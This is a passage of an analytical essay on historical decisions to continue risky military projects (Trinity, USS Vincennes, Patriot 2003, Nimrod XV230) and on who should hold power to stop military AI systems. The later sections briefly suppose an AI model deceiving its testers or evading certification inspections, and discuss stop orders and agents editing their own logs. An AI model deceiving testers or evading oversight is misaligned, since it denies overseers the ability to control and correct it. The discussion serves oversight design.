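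Above 1, the air cools and the reaction dies out.

Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller wrote up the calculation in Los Alamos report LA-602. Nobody had measured how readily nitrogen nuclei react with each other, so they chose an assumption that exaggerated the danger. Even so, the energy losses were greater than the gains at every temperature. The ratio of losses to gains was lowest, about 1.6, at just over 100 billion degrees, roughly a thousand times hotter than the inside of a fission bomb. No bomb then under consideration could heat enough air to that temperature. If a much larger one did, the electrons would lose even more energy to the radiation passing through the hot air.

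LA-602 concluded that it was unreasonable to expect the reaction to spread, and that the complexity of the argument and the lack of good experiments made further work "highly desirable". The report dates from August 1946, more than a year after the Trinity test, so it can't have persuaded anyone to go ahead. Hackaday dates it to about six months before Trinity, and other popular accounts repeat the mistake, but Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* gives the right year.

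Physicists had made earlier calculations. Hans Bethe, who led the theoretical physicists at Los Alamos, dismissed the idea that the atmosphere could ignite almost as soon as Teller raised it. In a 1991 interview quoted by the Physics Forums user undefined314, Bethe recalled that Teller had put Konopinski on the problem at Los Alamos and that Konopinski showed it was "incredibly impossible" to ignite the atmosphere.

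In the best-known version of the story, however, Arthur Compton, who ran the project's laboratory in Chicago, set a limit on the risk he would accept. He heard about the danger from Robert Oppenheimer in the summer of 1942. He called it "the ultimate catastrophe" and said it would be better to accept Nazi rule than to risk it. The novelist Pearl Buck, who interviewed him years later, wrote in 1959 that he had decided to stop the work if the chance of destroying the earth was more than about three in a million, and that the calculated chance came out slightly lower.

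The second half of that story is hard to believe, because an energy balance gives a ratio, such as 1.6, not a probability. Compton may have named three in a million as the most he would tolerate, or Buck may have misunderstood him. Compton described a stricter condition in his 1956 memoir. The physicists had to reach a firm conclusion that the bomb could not explode the air or the sea.

Even if the limit was real, it was not obviously cautious. With about 2.3 billion people alive in 1945, a three-in-a-million chance of killing everyone means about 7,000 expected deaths, not counting anyone not yet born. The Pentagon's current safety standard would rate the risk as Serious, because the probability is Remote and the worst severity category, Catastrophic, starts at a single death. A program executive officer could accept the risk, and a programme manager could do so if the chance were below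 one in a million.

It is unclear how far up the question went. Robert Serber, a physicist who was at the 1942 meetings, recalled that Compton's concern got into a document that went to Washington, where officials kept noticing it and asking about it. General Leslie Groves, who commanded the project, certainly knew by the night of the test, when he was annoyed to hear Enrico Fermi offering bets on whether the bomb would destroy New Mexico or the world. James Conant, one of the project's senior overseers, saw the flash and briefly thought the atmosphere had caught fire. No public record seems to show that anyone asked President Roosevelt or President Truman to accept the risk.

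Compton, Oppenheimer and Groves could each have delayed the work. They went on because they trusted the calculation and, at first, because they feared Germany would build a bomb before they did. Germany surrendered two months before Trinity, which removed that reason for haste, but the war with Japan continued.

This is the best of the four decisions, because someone raised the danger early and capable people tested the idea using pessimistic assumptions. The main weakness is that everyone who checked the work belonged to the project. Experts can get such calculations wrong. In 1954 the Castle Bravo hydrogen bomb exploded with about two and a half times the expected force because its designers had overlooked a reaction in one form of lithium. A similar error in the atmospheric calculation would probably not have mattered at the temperatures Trinity could reach, where the margin was far greater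 than 1.6. But the chance that the physicists had made a serious mistake was surely higher than three in a million.

### USS Vincennes, 1988

On 3 July 1988 the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Strait of Hormuz, killing all 290 people on board. The crew thought the Airbus was an Iranian F-14 fighter diving towards the ship. The fullest official account is the US Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988). It is usually called the Fogarty report, after Rear Admiral William Fogarty, who led the investigation.

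The airliner took off at 10:17 local time, 27 minutes late, from Bandar Abbas, an airport that Iran's air force also used. Vincennes was already firing at Iranian gunboats. One of its two main guns had jammed, and the captain, Will Rogers, was concentrating on the boats. The first missile hit the airliner just over seven minutes after the radar detected it.

The first mistake was identifying the airliner as an Iranian F-14. An aircraft's transponder answers radio queries with a code, and the airliner's gave a civilian code for the whole flight. However, an operator on Vincennes briefly received a military code that the navy associated with Iranian F-14s. He had selected the airliner on his screen, but for almost 90 seconds his equipment kept querying the area around the airport. The code probably came from a military aircraft on the ground there. After he announced an F-14, most of the team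 treated the airliner as one. An officer jumped up and said it might be a commercial aircraft, and Rogers raised his hand to show he had heard.

The second mistake came in the last minute, when a petty officer began reporting that the aircraft was descending. The ship's computers recorded the aircraft's altitude throughout, so Fogarty could compare the tapes with what the crew remembered.

| Airliner's distance from the ship (nautical miles) | What a crew member recalled seeing or hearing | What the tapes recorded |
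|---|---|---|
| 15 | 7,700 feet | 11,000 feet |
| 12 | A drop of 5,000 to 6,000 feet | 12,370 feet |
| 10, at launch | 7,800 feet | 12,950 feet |
| 8, at impact | 7,000 feet | 13,500 feet |

The airliner never descended before the missiles hit it. The altitude of 7,800 feet on the tapes was recorded 33 seconds after the impact, when the wreckage was falling into the sea. At least some of the crew seem to have remembered the number correctly but been wrong about when it appeared. The ship then reported to its superiors that the aircraft had been at 7,800 feet and descending. Admiral William Crowe, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, told the public something similar. The Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate* lists this among several errors in his first account, including the claim that the airliner was outside its normal air corridor.

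No one knows for certain why the petty officer reported a descent. Navy medical experts suggested "scenario fulfillment", in which a person under stress is so sure of what is happening that he misreads anything that doesn't fit. Fogarty also thought the petty officer might have confused the aircraft's falling range with its altitude. The Naval History and Heritage Command's *The Fog of War* gives another explanation. The computer had given the airliner a new track number and reassigned its old one, 4474, to a distant US Navy jet. When Rogers asked about track 4474, he was told that it was descending at 450 knots, which was true of the jet.

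The Fogarty report rejects one kind of mix-up over track numbers, but its timeline gives the newer explanation some support. About two minutes before the missiles were fired, an operator selected track 4474 for five seconds, when it was 110 miles away and flying at 448 knots. This could explain why the captain heard about a descent, but it can't easily explain why a petty officer kept reporting one, mile after mile, while his own screen showed the right aircraft climbing.

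#### The checks that failed

Rogers had permission to fire when the aircraft was 20 miles away, but he waited, partly because he had detected no radar signals from it. He learned of the possible threat three minutes and 40 seconds before he decided to fire, and the reports that the aircraft was descending reached him in the last 20 to 30 seconds. His air-warfare adviser had a display in front of him that would have shown at a glance that it was climbing. The adviser didn't look at it, and later told investigators that "data to me doesn't mean anything, because I reacted to people".

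The large screens Rogers was using couldn't show altitude as it changed. He had also moved his best air-warfare officer into the adviser's seat and put an inexperienced officer in that officer's previous seat. General George Crist, head of US Central Command, wrote that the change removed a double check on what the operators were reporting.

Rear Admiral Anthony Less, who commanded the task force from another ship, told Rogers to warn the aircraft first, then approved the plan to fire if it didn't turn away. The admiral had no usable data link and could not check the identification in time. The captain of the frigate USS Sides, about 18 miles from Vincennes, had decided that the aircraft was no threat. The Naval History and Heritage Command reports that he kept this to himself because he assumed the cruiser's more advanced radar gave it a better picture.

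The danger to airliners was already known. On 8 June, warnings from another American ship had made a British Airways flight turn, causing a near miss with a second civilian aircraft, and the American embassy had apologised. The task force didn't send its ships any airline schedules until 28 June, five days before the shooting. It also told them to label every aircraft coming from Iran "unknown assumed enemy". A less redacted copy of the US Department of Defense report shows that Crist ordered a correction to this rule afterwards.

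Rogers had reasons to fear waiting. In May 1987 an Iraqi aircraft had hit the frigate USS Stark with two missiles, killing 37 sailors, and the navy had then told its captains that they didn't have to be shot at before they responded. Intelligence had also warned of an attack around the Fourth of July. But Vincennes had got into a difficult position by chasing the gunboats. ADST's *USS Vincennes Shoots Down Iran Air Flight 655* (2014) places the cruiser in Iranian territorial waters during the pursuit, while its radio warnings to the airliner said it was in international waters. The investigation gave much less attention to the decision to chase the boats than to the decision to fire.

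#### What followed

Fogarty recommended no punishment for anyone. Crist disagreed and gave the air-warfare adviser a mild letter of censure. Crowe thought this inappropriate, and the defense secretary, Frank Carlucci, had the letter withdrawn. Crowe also argued that Iran was mainly responsible because it let an airliner fly into a gunfight. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Pentagon Admits Error in Downing Iranian Jet, Clears Captain, Crew*, Carlucci said that President Reagan agreed with the findings. In 1996 the United States agreed to pay $61.8 million to the victims' families without admitting liability.

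The practical recommendations were better, and included showing altitude on the large screens, wording warnings so that a pilot could tell who they were for, and training crews with simulated airliners among the attackers. Fogarty also concluded that if Rogers had relied only on the computer's data, he might not have fired. The software had worked, but the people using it had relied on their own account of events instead of its data.

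### The Patriot shootings, 2003

During the invasion of Iraq, Patriot batteries made the opposite mistake. On 23 March 2003, one shot down a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait, killing both crew members. On 2 April, another shot down a US Navy F/A-18, killing its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White. In a third incident, according to Fox News' *Patriot Missile Problems Caused Friendly Fire Deaths*, a Patriot mistakenly tracked an American fighter, which bombed the battery's radar.

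The software had classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars, and the F/A-18 as a ballistic missile. The Defense Science Board (2005), a group of outside experts that advises the defense secretary, identified three main shortfalls. The system for recognising friendly aircraft by transponder "performed very poorly". Batteries often had little information from other radars. Patriot's operating protocol was largely automatic, and its crews had learned to trust the software.

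That protocol made sense for the heavy missile attacks that Patriot's designers had in mind. In Iraq, the batteries engaged nine ballistic missiles in 30 days, about one every three days, while coalition aircraft flew some 41,000 sorties. That is more than 4,000 friendly flights for each enemy missile. Even a very accurate classifier will make mistakes at this ratio. If each of 60 batteries had one chance to misidentify each sortie, there would have been about 2.5 million chances. With an error rate of one in a million, the probability of at least one error would be

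1 − (1 − 1/1,000,000)²,⁴⁶⁰,⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 91%

The two shootings amount to one for every 20,500 sorties, and an ordinary test programme could easily have missed a fault that rare. Most batteries never detected most of the aircraft, so there were fewer opportunities to shoot at a friendly aircraft than the number of sorties suggests. The shootings were a much larger share of Patriot's confirmed targets. Two of the 11, or 18%, were friendly aircraft, and the other nine were missiles.

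#### What the army already knew

The transponder problem had appeared in many training exercises. The Board wrote that the poor performance was "not exactly a surprise" and that it was still puzzled why the problem "never garners enough resolve and support" to be fixed properly. The people concerned could all see the fault, but apparently no one had both the duty and the money to fix it.

After the shootings, the army asked John Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the Army Research Laboratory who had worked on Patriot in its early years, to study its operators. He gives his fullest account in *Patriot Wars* (2017), where he blames decisions the army made long before the war. Developers automated as much as they could without considering what this would leave the crew to do. The army then treated automation as a reason to require less expertise from crews. They practised set drills and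 had little training in deciding whether the software was wrong. Early operational tests had shown that the software could misclassify what it was tracking, but the army neither fully corrected this nor made sure crews knew about it.

Hawley argues that supervising an automatic weapon is harder than it looks, because a supervisor gets far less practice than someone who does the job by hand. A cheaper, less experienced crew can operate such a system on an ordinary day, but that crew is also the last protection against the system's errors.

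The Tornado shooting fits this description. A British board of inquiry found that the battery's communications equipment had not yet arrived, so its crew were working largely on their own. They had about a minute to decide whether to fire. The board also found that their training had focused on generic threats, not on spotting false alarms. The Tornado's transponder had probably failed, and the software's definition of an anti-radiation missile was too broad for the conditions.

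#### The decision to keep firing

The batteries stayed in use during the ten days between the two shootings. This is the clearest decision to continue of the four cases, because everyone knew after the first shooting that Patriot could kill friendly aircrew. The Board's summary doesn't discuss why commanders kept using the batteries, but an obvious reason is that Iraq was still launching missiles, the coalition feared chemical warheads, and one hit on a crowded camp could have killed far more people than the Tornado shooting did.

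Paul Scharre, a former Pentagon official, writes in *Army of None* (2018) that commanders kept launchers on standby as a precaution, so that a crew would have to make them ready before a missile could leave. On 2 April a false missile track appeared, and an officer told a battery to make its launchers ready. With its software still in automatic mode, the battery fired two missiles as soon as the launchers were ready, although nobody had given an order to fire.

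If this account is right, the commanders had withdrawn a permission from the system, but a single order could still restore both that permission and the power to fire. Turning off automatic fire would have been a stronger precaution. It would have slowed the crews' response to a missile somewhat, but Iraq was not firing the large salvos for which the automatic mode was designed. The commanders were probably right to keep the batteries running, but it is less clear that they were right to leave the automatic mode available.

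#### A success with three deaths

The US Army's *Army Announces Patriot Missile System's Performance In Operation Iraqi Freedom* (2004) reported that Patriot had destroyed all nine of the missiles it engaged. The Defense Science Board counted eight successes and one probable success, and called Patriot's missile defence a substantial success. The army's count covers only the missiles that Patriot engaged, and the Arms Control Association's *Army Report Details Patriot Record in Iraq War* notes that the army didn't fully explain why it had failed to target several others.

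The Board recommended repairing the transponder system, setting safe corridors for returning aircraft and giving operators more control over the system's major actions. SpaceNews summarised the Board's view as being that Patriot had too much autonomy. That criticism is fair but incomplete, because more control for operators would have achieved little without the training that Hawley wanted. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado had a minute in which to object, but did not because they trusted the software.

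### RAF Nimrod XV230, 2006

In the last case, nobody had to make a decision within a minute. On 2 September 2006, Nimrod XV230, a Royal Air Force surveillance aircraft, caught fire over Afghanistan after taking on fuel from a tanker. Aerossurance's *Loss of RAF Nimrod MR2 XV230 and the Haddon-Cave Review* reports that the crew got a fire warning 11 minutes after refuelling, and that within another minute the fire had broken through the pressure hull. They turned towards Kandahar, but the aircraft exploded before they could land. All 14 people on board died.

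Leaking fuel had touched an exposed pipe carrying very hot air. The fire started in a part of the aircraft that the crew could not reach and had no fire protection, according to Human Factors 101's *A failure of leadership, culture and priorities*. Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer the government asked to investigate, traced the danger to three stages of the aircraft's development. Its designers had fitted a hot-air pipe near the fuel system in the 1960s. Engineers added a second hot-air system from 1979, and later a permanent in-flight refuelling system, which could make fuel overflow near the hot pipes. The three features together were much more dangerous than any one alone.

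#### The safety case

Engineers are supposed to find such combinations when they prepare a safety case. They list and grade the hazards, much as they do under the American standard, and should close a hazard only when they have evidence that they have dealt with it or that the remaining risk is tolerable. British rules introduced in September 2002 made safety cases compulsory for military aircraft, including old ones like the Nimrod.

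BAE Systems, the aircraft's manufacturer, did the first two phases of the work from 2001. The Ministry of Defence's Nimrod team did the third, and QinetiQ, a defence technology company, was the independent adviser. Haddon-Cave called the result "a lamentable job from start to finish" in a passage reproduced in the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *The Nimrod Review*.

When BAE Systems handed over its work in 2004, it had left about 40% of the hazards open and 30% unclassified. Hazard H73, which later destroyed XV230, was in both groups. Many of these entries had only a vague note that somebody should do further work. Haddon-Cave found that the company gave its customer the impression the job was complete and deliberately did not disclose how much was unfinished.

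The ministry's team had given the task to a fairly junior person with little supervision, and signed off the company's work without reading it properly. It then had to settle the open hazards itself, and rated H73 as tolerable because it judged such a fire very unlikely. QinetiQ didn't check the work thoroughly either, though its approval gave the ministry confidence. Each of the three organisations could therefore point to somebody else who had looked at the safety case.

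The people involved mostly believed that the Nimrod was safe anyway, because it had flown for more than 30 years. That record was weaker evidence than it seemed, because the risk had only recently grown. The aircraft had no permanent refuelling equipment in its early decades, and it refuelled in the air much more often once it began flying long missions over Afghanistan.

In November 2004 a hot-air duct burst on another Nimrod, XV227, and damaged its structure. According to the review's summary, reproduced in Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod XV230*, this should have been a "wake up call". Engineers treated it mainly as a fault in one duct and did not re-examine the fire hazard in the safety case.

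#### Officials, contractors and money

*Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* (Haddon-Cave, 2017) described the immediate cause as a purely technical failure. An earlier speech, *Leadership & culture, principles & professionalism, simplicity & safety* (Haddon-Cave, 2013), attributed the deeper causes to organisation and management. From 1998 the ministry had gone through repeated cuts and reorganisations, and its leaders wanted to reduce the cost of supporting equipment by a fifth. Haddon-Cave's review found that these changes had weakened the system for keeping aircraft safe and distracted the people in it.

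The head of the Nimrod team was responsible for the aircraft's budget and availability as well as its airworthiness. He could have refused to accept the safety case, and senior officers could have grounded the fleet. They did neither because none of them thought the aircraft's safety was seriously in doubt. The risk of a fire was accepted through a database entry marked "tolerable".

The review criticised ten people by name, five from the ministry and the armed forces, three from BAE Systems and two from QinetiQ. Haddon-Cave's test, quoted in SKYbrary's *Nimrod Review*, was whether their conduct fell "well below the standards" that others could reasonably expect, given their rank and role. Pennington points out in *Normalisation of Deviance* that the review had no statutory powers and sat in the ministry's premises, but he thought its conclusions left no doubt about its independence. The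 ministry accepted that the safety system had failed and set up a new authority for military aviation.

The Nimrods, however, kept flying after the crash. The RAF switched off the second hot-air system and, after another fuel leak in November 2007, stopped refuelling the aircraft in flight. In May 2008 a coroner said that the Nimrod had never been airworthy and that the fleet should stay on the ground until it met the required standard. The government refused, arguing that the changes had made the aircraft safe enough. This version retired in March 2010 without another such fire. The second decision to continue was much better than the first, because the RAF had at least removed the source of heat and the main source of the leaking fuel.

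### What recurs and what does not

| | Trinity | USS Vincennes | Patriot, 2003 | Nimrod XV230 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What people knew | The air might ignite, though calculations showed that it wouldn't | Screens showed an aircraft climbing and using a civilian code | Friendly aircraft were hard to identify; after 23 March, one had been shot down | A fire hazard was still open and a hot-air duct had burst |
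| Who knew | The project's scientists and some officials | Console operators; the captain of USS Sides had his own correct assessment | Testers and the army; after the Tornado, commanders too | BAE Systems and the ministry's Nimrod team |
| Who could have stopped | Compton, Oppenheimer or Groves | Rogers or Less | Battery crews and commanders | The head of the Nimrod team or senior officers |
| Why they went on | They trusted the calculation and were at war | They believed an attack was less than a minute away | Iraq was still firing missiles | The aircraft had flown for 30 years |
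| What changed | Physicists kept studying the problem | The navy sought better displays, warnings and training | The Board urged more operator control and better identification | The RAF removed the main hazards; the ministry created a new authority |

In three of the four cases, people relied on a check that someone else had not made. The adviser on Vincennes trusted a petty officer, and the captain of the Sides trusted the cruiser's radar. Patriot crews trusted their software. The ministry, BAE Systems and QinetiQ were each reassured by the others' involvement. Trinity was the exception, because Bethe and Konopinski did the calculation themselves.

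In the three cases that ended in deaths, somebody had useful information before the accident, and it was usually simple: an altitude, a poor test result or an open entry in a hazard list. The decision-makers needed to see that information and have a reason to take it seriously, more than they needed extra data. It would have helped to give one person the job of looking for evidence against the prevailing view, with the right to interrupt.

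Time pressure explains only part of what went wrong in these cases. Rogers and the Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado had about a minute to decide, but the Nimrod team had years, and the army had known about Patriot's identification problems since well before the war. Even on Vincennes, the adviser could have read the altitude in a second or two. The crews who had to decide quickly were mostly dealing with weaknesses that others had had plenty of time to fix.

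The cases also point to different conclusions about whether to trust people or machines. On Vincennes the computer had the right data and the crew got it wrong, while with Patriot the software was wrong and the crews trusted it. A rule that operators should always defer to the software would have saved Flight 655 but not the Tornado. A second, independent source of information about the target, such as the Sides' assessment or a working link to another radar, would have helped in both cases.

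The people who continued did not always do so out of recklessness or to protect their careers. Cost cuts were important in the Nimrod case but had little to do with Rogers's decision on the Vincennes. The military reasons for continuing were strong in 1945 and 2003, and would have been strong on the Vincennes if the aircraft had been an F-14.

These four cases cannot show how often it is a mistake to continue. Three are famous because people died. Suppose 1,000 projects each receive a warning and carry on, and ten end in disaster. A historian who studies only those ten will find an ignored warning every time, but the other 990 projects ignored similar warnings and came to no harm. If ten of another 1,000 projects failed without any warning, then the warnings in the first group predicted nothing.

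Hindsight also makes the important warning look clearer than it was. Hazard H73 was one of dozens of open entries, and Rogers received several true reports along with the false ones. The Trinity case is biased in a different way, because nobody would have been left to write about a test that ignited the atmosphere. The calculation is therefore better evidence of the quality of the decision than the good outcome is.

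Some decisions to continue also turned out reasonably well. The Nimrods flew for another three and a half years, and the Patriots went on defending troops. A fair estimate of how such decisions usually turn out would need a list of every warning that programmes received, what they did about it and what happened next. The repository of failures and near misses proposed in the Senate's draft defence bill could supply part of that list, but only if programmes also had to report warnings that were not followed by a failure or near miss.

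## Who should be able to stop a project: commanders, an independent body, Congress or the supplier

The head of the Nimrod team could have grounded the fleet, but he was also responsible for its budget and for having enough aircraft ready to fly. Other people could have the power to stop a military AI system. A commander could switch off the fuel-convoy agent tonight, an independent engineer could refuse to certify next month's version, and Congress could cut the agent's funding next year. If the supplier had kept remote access, it could disable the agent without asking anybody.

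Several of these four parties can each have the power to stop a project, and they don't all need it at the same stage. But each extra person who can stop a system makes it less dependable for the people using it.

### Commanders

Armies put one person in charge of each operation because two people with equal authority may give contradictory orders under fire. If an outside engineer could switch off the air base's gun during a drone attack, the base commander would have to answer for deaths that resulted from the engineer's decision. The commander also knows things the engineer doesn't, such as how many drones are coming and whether the base can manage without the gun.

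There is also a democratic argument for leaving the decision to commanders. Voters elect the president, who commands the forces through a defense secretary confirmed by the Senate, but they don't elect engineers. In NSPM-11, its national security AI memorandum, the White House describes "an unbroken chain of command and accountability" that runs from the democratic process to the people who carry out a mission. In *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved*, Horowitz, a former Pentagon official, writes that experts from both parties have argued for years that human commanders should answer for military AI.

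The main objection to letting commanders decide is that they want the system whose danger they are judging. A general who has waited two years for a targeting system will tend to see a strange log entry as a small fault. Horowitz argues that accountability inside the chain of command works only if the people enforcing it respect checks on their own power, and he questions whether anyone trusts the present White House to do so.

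Commanders can reply that they also have the most to lose, because a faulty system may kill their own soldiers. They can share the power to stop a project without giving up command. On an American aircraft carrier, any sailor on the flight deck who sees a danger can halt flight operations without asking an officer first, but the officers still decide when flying resumes.

This works well for dangers that a sailor can see, such as a loose tool on the deck. It would also work for the fuel agent, if the clerk who noticed its odd bookings could suspend them. It would not help with a model that has learned to deceive its testers, because a single unit sees only a small part of what the model does.

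### The submarine safety programme

An independent technical authority can refuse safety approval and does not report to the manager responsible for cost and schedule. The US Navy created the best-known example after a disaster.

On 10 April 1963 the submarine USS Thresher sank during a deep-diving test off New England, killing all 129 people on board. Navy investigators concluded that a pipe joint in the engine room had probably failed, and that the spray had damaged electrical equipment and led to a reactor shutdown. The crew tried to surface by forcing water out of the ballast tanks with compressed air, but moisture in the air apparently froze and blocked the flow. Some analysts think an electrical fault came first.

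During Thresher's last stay in the shipyard, inspectors tested 145 of its roughly 3,000 silver-brazed joints with ultrasound and found about 14% of them below standard. The yard did not test the rest. If the tested joints were typical, Thresher went to sea with about 400 substandard joints.

The navy set up its submarine safety programme, SUBSAFE, within two months. It covers only the parts that keep water out of a submarine and those that bring it back to the surface if water gets in. Its main rules are:

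- Certification depends on "objective quality evidence", meaning records of measurements or tests that another person can check. An experienced welder's opinion is not enough.
- The programme manager controls cost and schedule, but a separate technical authority sets the standards and decides on any exception. A third office audits whether everyone has complied.
- Work on a certified part reopens its certification, and the submarine cannot dive normally again until the new work has its own evidence.
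- The certificate lasts only while the submarine's inspections are up to date.

The navy lost 16 submarines in accidents between 1915 and 1963, or one every three years. In the more than 60 years since, it has lost one, USS Scorpion, which sank in May 1968 with 99 men and had no SUBSAFE certificate. The navy had postponed the full work required for certification and kept the submarine at sea under a depth limit. Nobody knows for certain why Scorpion sank, so certification might not have saved it.

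These figures slightly overstate SUBSAFE's effect, because many of the 16 were primitive boats from before the Second World War. From 1945 until the loss of Thresher, the navy lost three submarines in accidents, about one every six years. One sank after a collision and another after a fire, and SUBSAFE might not have prevented either loss. Even so, at that rate the navy would have lost about ten more by now. Better designs and training must have helped, but SUBSAFE probably deserves much of the credit.

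An independent body can still be fooled by a supplier. From 1985 to 2017, a metallurgist at a foundry that made steel castings for submarine hulls falsified strength and toughness results for at least 240 batches, and audits missed it for three decades. An AI authority that relied on a supplier's own test results could be deceived in the same way.

SUBSAFE's narrow scope is the feature most worth copying. It covers a submarine's hull and piping, not the quality of the captain's decisions. An AI authority could similarly certify that the fuel agent can reach only a listed set of accounts, that a stop order also halts the booking service, and that the agent cannot alter its own log. It would not have to certify that the agent plans well. Engineers can test each of these three properties and repeat the tests after every update. But a certificate for the agent would be weaker than one for a hull,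 because the agent might look for a way around the inspection.

### Britain's aviation regulator

Britain set up the Military Aviation Authority in April 2010, after the Nimrod review. Since 2015 it has been part of the Defence Safety Authority, which also covers other military activities. The aviation regulator writes the safety rules for military flying, audits the units and companies that must follow them, and can withhold or withdraw its approval. Commanders, as duty holders, still decide whether their aircraft fly on a given day.

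The regulator is not fully independent, because it is inside the Ministry of Defence and many of its staff are serving officers who may later work for the organisations they inspected. However, unlike the head of the Nimrod team, none of them has to deliver an aircraft on time.

A long approval process doesn't guarantee a safe aircraft. The British Army's Watchkeeper surveillance drone was due in service in 2010 but was not approved until 2014, partly because its developers had to satisfy the stricter rules that followed the Nimrod review. At least five Watchkeepers had crashed by the middle of 2018, though nobody was killed. It is impossible to know how many would have crashed without the extra work.

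### The cuts to the Pentagon's testing office

The nearest American equivalent for weapons in general is the office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation. Congress created it in 1983 because many members did not trust the armed forces to judge their own weapons. The director reports to both the defense secretary and Congress, and a major programme cannot go into full production until the director has reported on its tests. But the director can't forbid production, so the office is not quite an independent technical authority.

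Even without a veto, the office can help end a bad project. In the early 1980s the army was buying the Sergeant York, an anti-aircraft gun with a computer that helped find and track targets. At a demonstration in 1982 the gun reportedly swung its barrels towards the stand where officers were watching, but the army continued the project. Congress then held back money until the gun had gone through realistic tests, and the new office reported the poor results. In August 1985 Defense Secretary Caspar Weinberger cancelled the project, which had cost about $1.8 billion.

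In May 2025 Hegseth cut the office from 94 people to 46 and ended its contractor support, which he expected to save more than $300 million a year. He said a review had found redundant and non-essential work that the law did not require and that slowed the delivery of weapons. His point about duplication has some merit, since the services run their own operational tests and the office mainly oversees them. CNN, citing unnamed sources, reported that the office's plan to oversee tests of Golden Dome, President Trump's missile defence project, had contributed to the decision.

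The office was overseeing more than 200 programmes, so its remaining staff would have more than four each, even if all of them worked only on oversight. That leaves little time to learn how to test a new kind of AI.

### Delay and the shortage of experts

An independent authority for military AI would need people who understand neural networks, hold security clearances and don't expect their next job to come from a supplier. Few people meet all three conditions, and AI companies can pay them far more than a government can. If ten such people worked in pairs and each review took a month, they could finish 60 reviews a year, but 40 systems that changed their model every three months would need 160. Since the Pentagon wants new models within 30 days of release, the authority would either delay most of them or start approving them without reviewing them properly.

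Supporters can answer that the authority should review far fewer things. If all 40 systems used the same stop service, the authority's engineers could certify it once and then spend most of their time on the systems that can kill people or cannot be easily stopped. A deadline would also help. If the authority missed it, the request could go to a senior official, who would have to either wait or accept the risk in writing. The programme would know when to expect a decision, and nobody could treat silence as approval.

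The programme manager should probably keep his power to accept Medium and Low risks, but somebody outside the programme should check how he rates them.

### Congress

The Constitution gives Congress the power to fund the armed forces and to make rules for them. Its members are elected, and they can demand documents and testimony that officials would never give a journalist. Vinh Nguyen, a former chief responsible AI officer at the National Security Agency, argues in his half of the piece with Horowitz that Congress should have the authority to set limits on national security AI. He wants it to write the main parts of NSPM-11 and the revised rules on autonomous weapons into law, and to fund independent evaluation.

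Congress currently has more ways to learn about a project than to stop it. For example, the committees hear about a waiver of the senior review only after the deputy secretary has granted it.

The 2026 defence authorisation act also ordered the Pentagon to set up an AI Futures Steering Committee by 1 April 2026. The committee must work out how the department should evaluate, adopt and govern AI more advanced than anything it now has, including systems that match people at most tasks. It must report to Congress by 31 January 2027 and closes at the end of that year. It cannot halt a project. Its chairs, the deputy defense secretary and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, know the subject but are hardly outsiders. The deputy secretary can waive the senior review of an autonomous weapon, and the vice chairman has to approve the weapon at both stages of that review.

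#### The 2027 act and the election

There was still no final 2027 act in late November. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's *Defense Readout* (2026) reports that the House passed its version by 216 votes to 212 on 22 July. It also reports that the Senate committee approved a different bill by 18 to 9, but that a vote to begin debate in the full Senate failed, 50 to 46, on 14 July. Staff from the two committees have been negotiating a compromise since then, and Defense Daily's *HASC Chair Rogers Casts Doubt On ‘Right To Repair’ Reform* describes that work as still under way.

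The Senate bill that Liang described would require the senior review by law, but the final text will determine whether that requirement is enacted. The bill would also authorise a command for robotic and autonomous systems, which could make such weapons easier to organise even if the review made them harder to approve.

Democrats won both chambers on 3 November and will take over the committees when the new Congress meets on 3 January 2027. If the present Congress has not passed the act by then, both bills expire and the new Congress must start again. Adam Smith, who is in line to chair the House Armed Services Committee, has made oversight of the Pentagon his party's top priority there and wants to bring back a subcommittee for investigations. The Steering Committee's report is due four weeks after the handover, so it should reach people who are keen to question it.

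Congress has barred the Pentagon from starting most new programmes until 11 December through a temporary funding law. The law applies to safe and dangerous projects alike, and existing programmes can continue. If the fuel agent were a new programme, the law could delay it for months for reasons unrelated to the trucks, but it would not stop an agent already in service.

#### Too slow to stop a system

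Critics of giving Congress more control can point to this year's bill, which members could not agree to begin debating in July. They can argue that Congress would not act fast enough to stop an agent at 02:00. Members also depend on what the Pentagon tells them, and many want to protect a factory in their district. The administration may reject some limits, as earlier disputes over the 2026 act showed.

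But Congress doesn't need to judge each warning. It can decide who must have the power to stop a system and require that person to report when they use it. The testing office shows the value of this approach and a weakness in it. Congress guaranteed the office a director and direct access to the committees but set no minimum number of staff, so Hegseth could cut its staff in half without a vote. A law creating an AI authority would need to protect the authority's staff and budget as well as its existence.

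### What Anthropic and the Pentagon wanted

A supplier has a claim to some say in whether a project stops, because it trained the model and sees it fail for many customers. It may find dangerous behavior months before any one army unit could. The 2026 dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon tested the limits of that claim.

The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) draws on emails and sworn statements from both sides. It records that American defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's Claude since 2024. The terms for the Pentagon were looser than the public ones and allowed, for example, offensive cyber operations, but they had always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. While those limits were in force, a Pentagon agency gave Anthropic a top secret facility clearance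 after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 the department awarded it an agreement worth up to $200 million.

That autumn the Pentagon asked Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses" instead. Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept the two on lethal autonomous warfare and surveillance. Dario Amodei, its chief executive, argued that Claude could not yet carry out such warfare reliably, and that AI allowed kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. He wrote that Anthropic's proposals came from its understanding of how its models behave, including their "edge cases, and failure modes". He also accepted that the Pentagon makes military decisions, and offered to help it move to another supplier.

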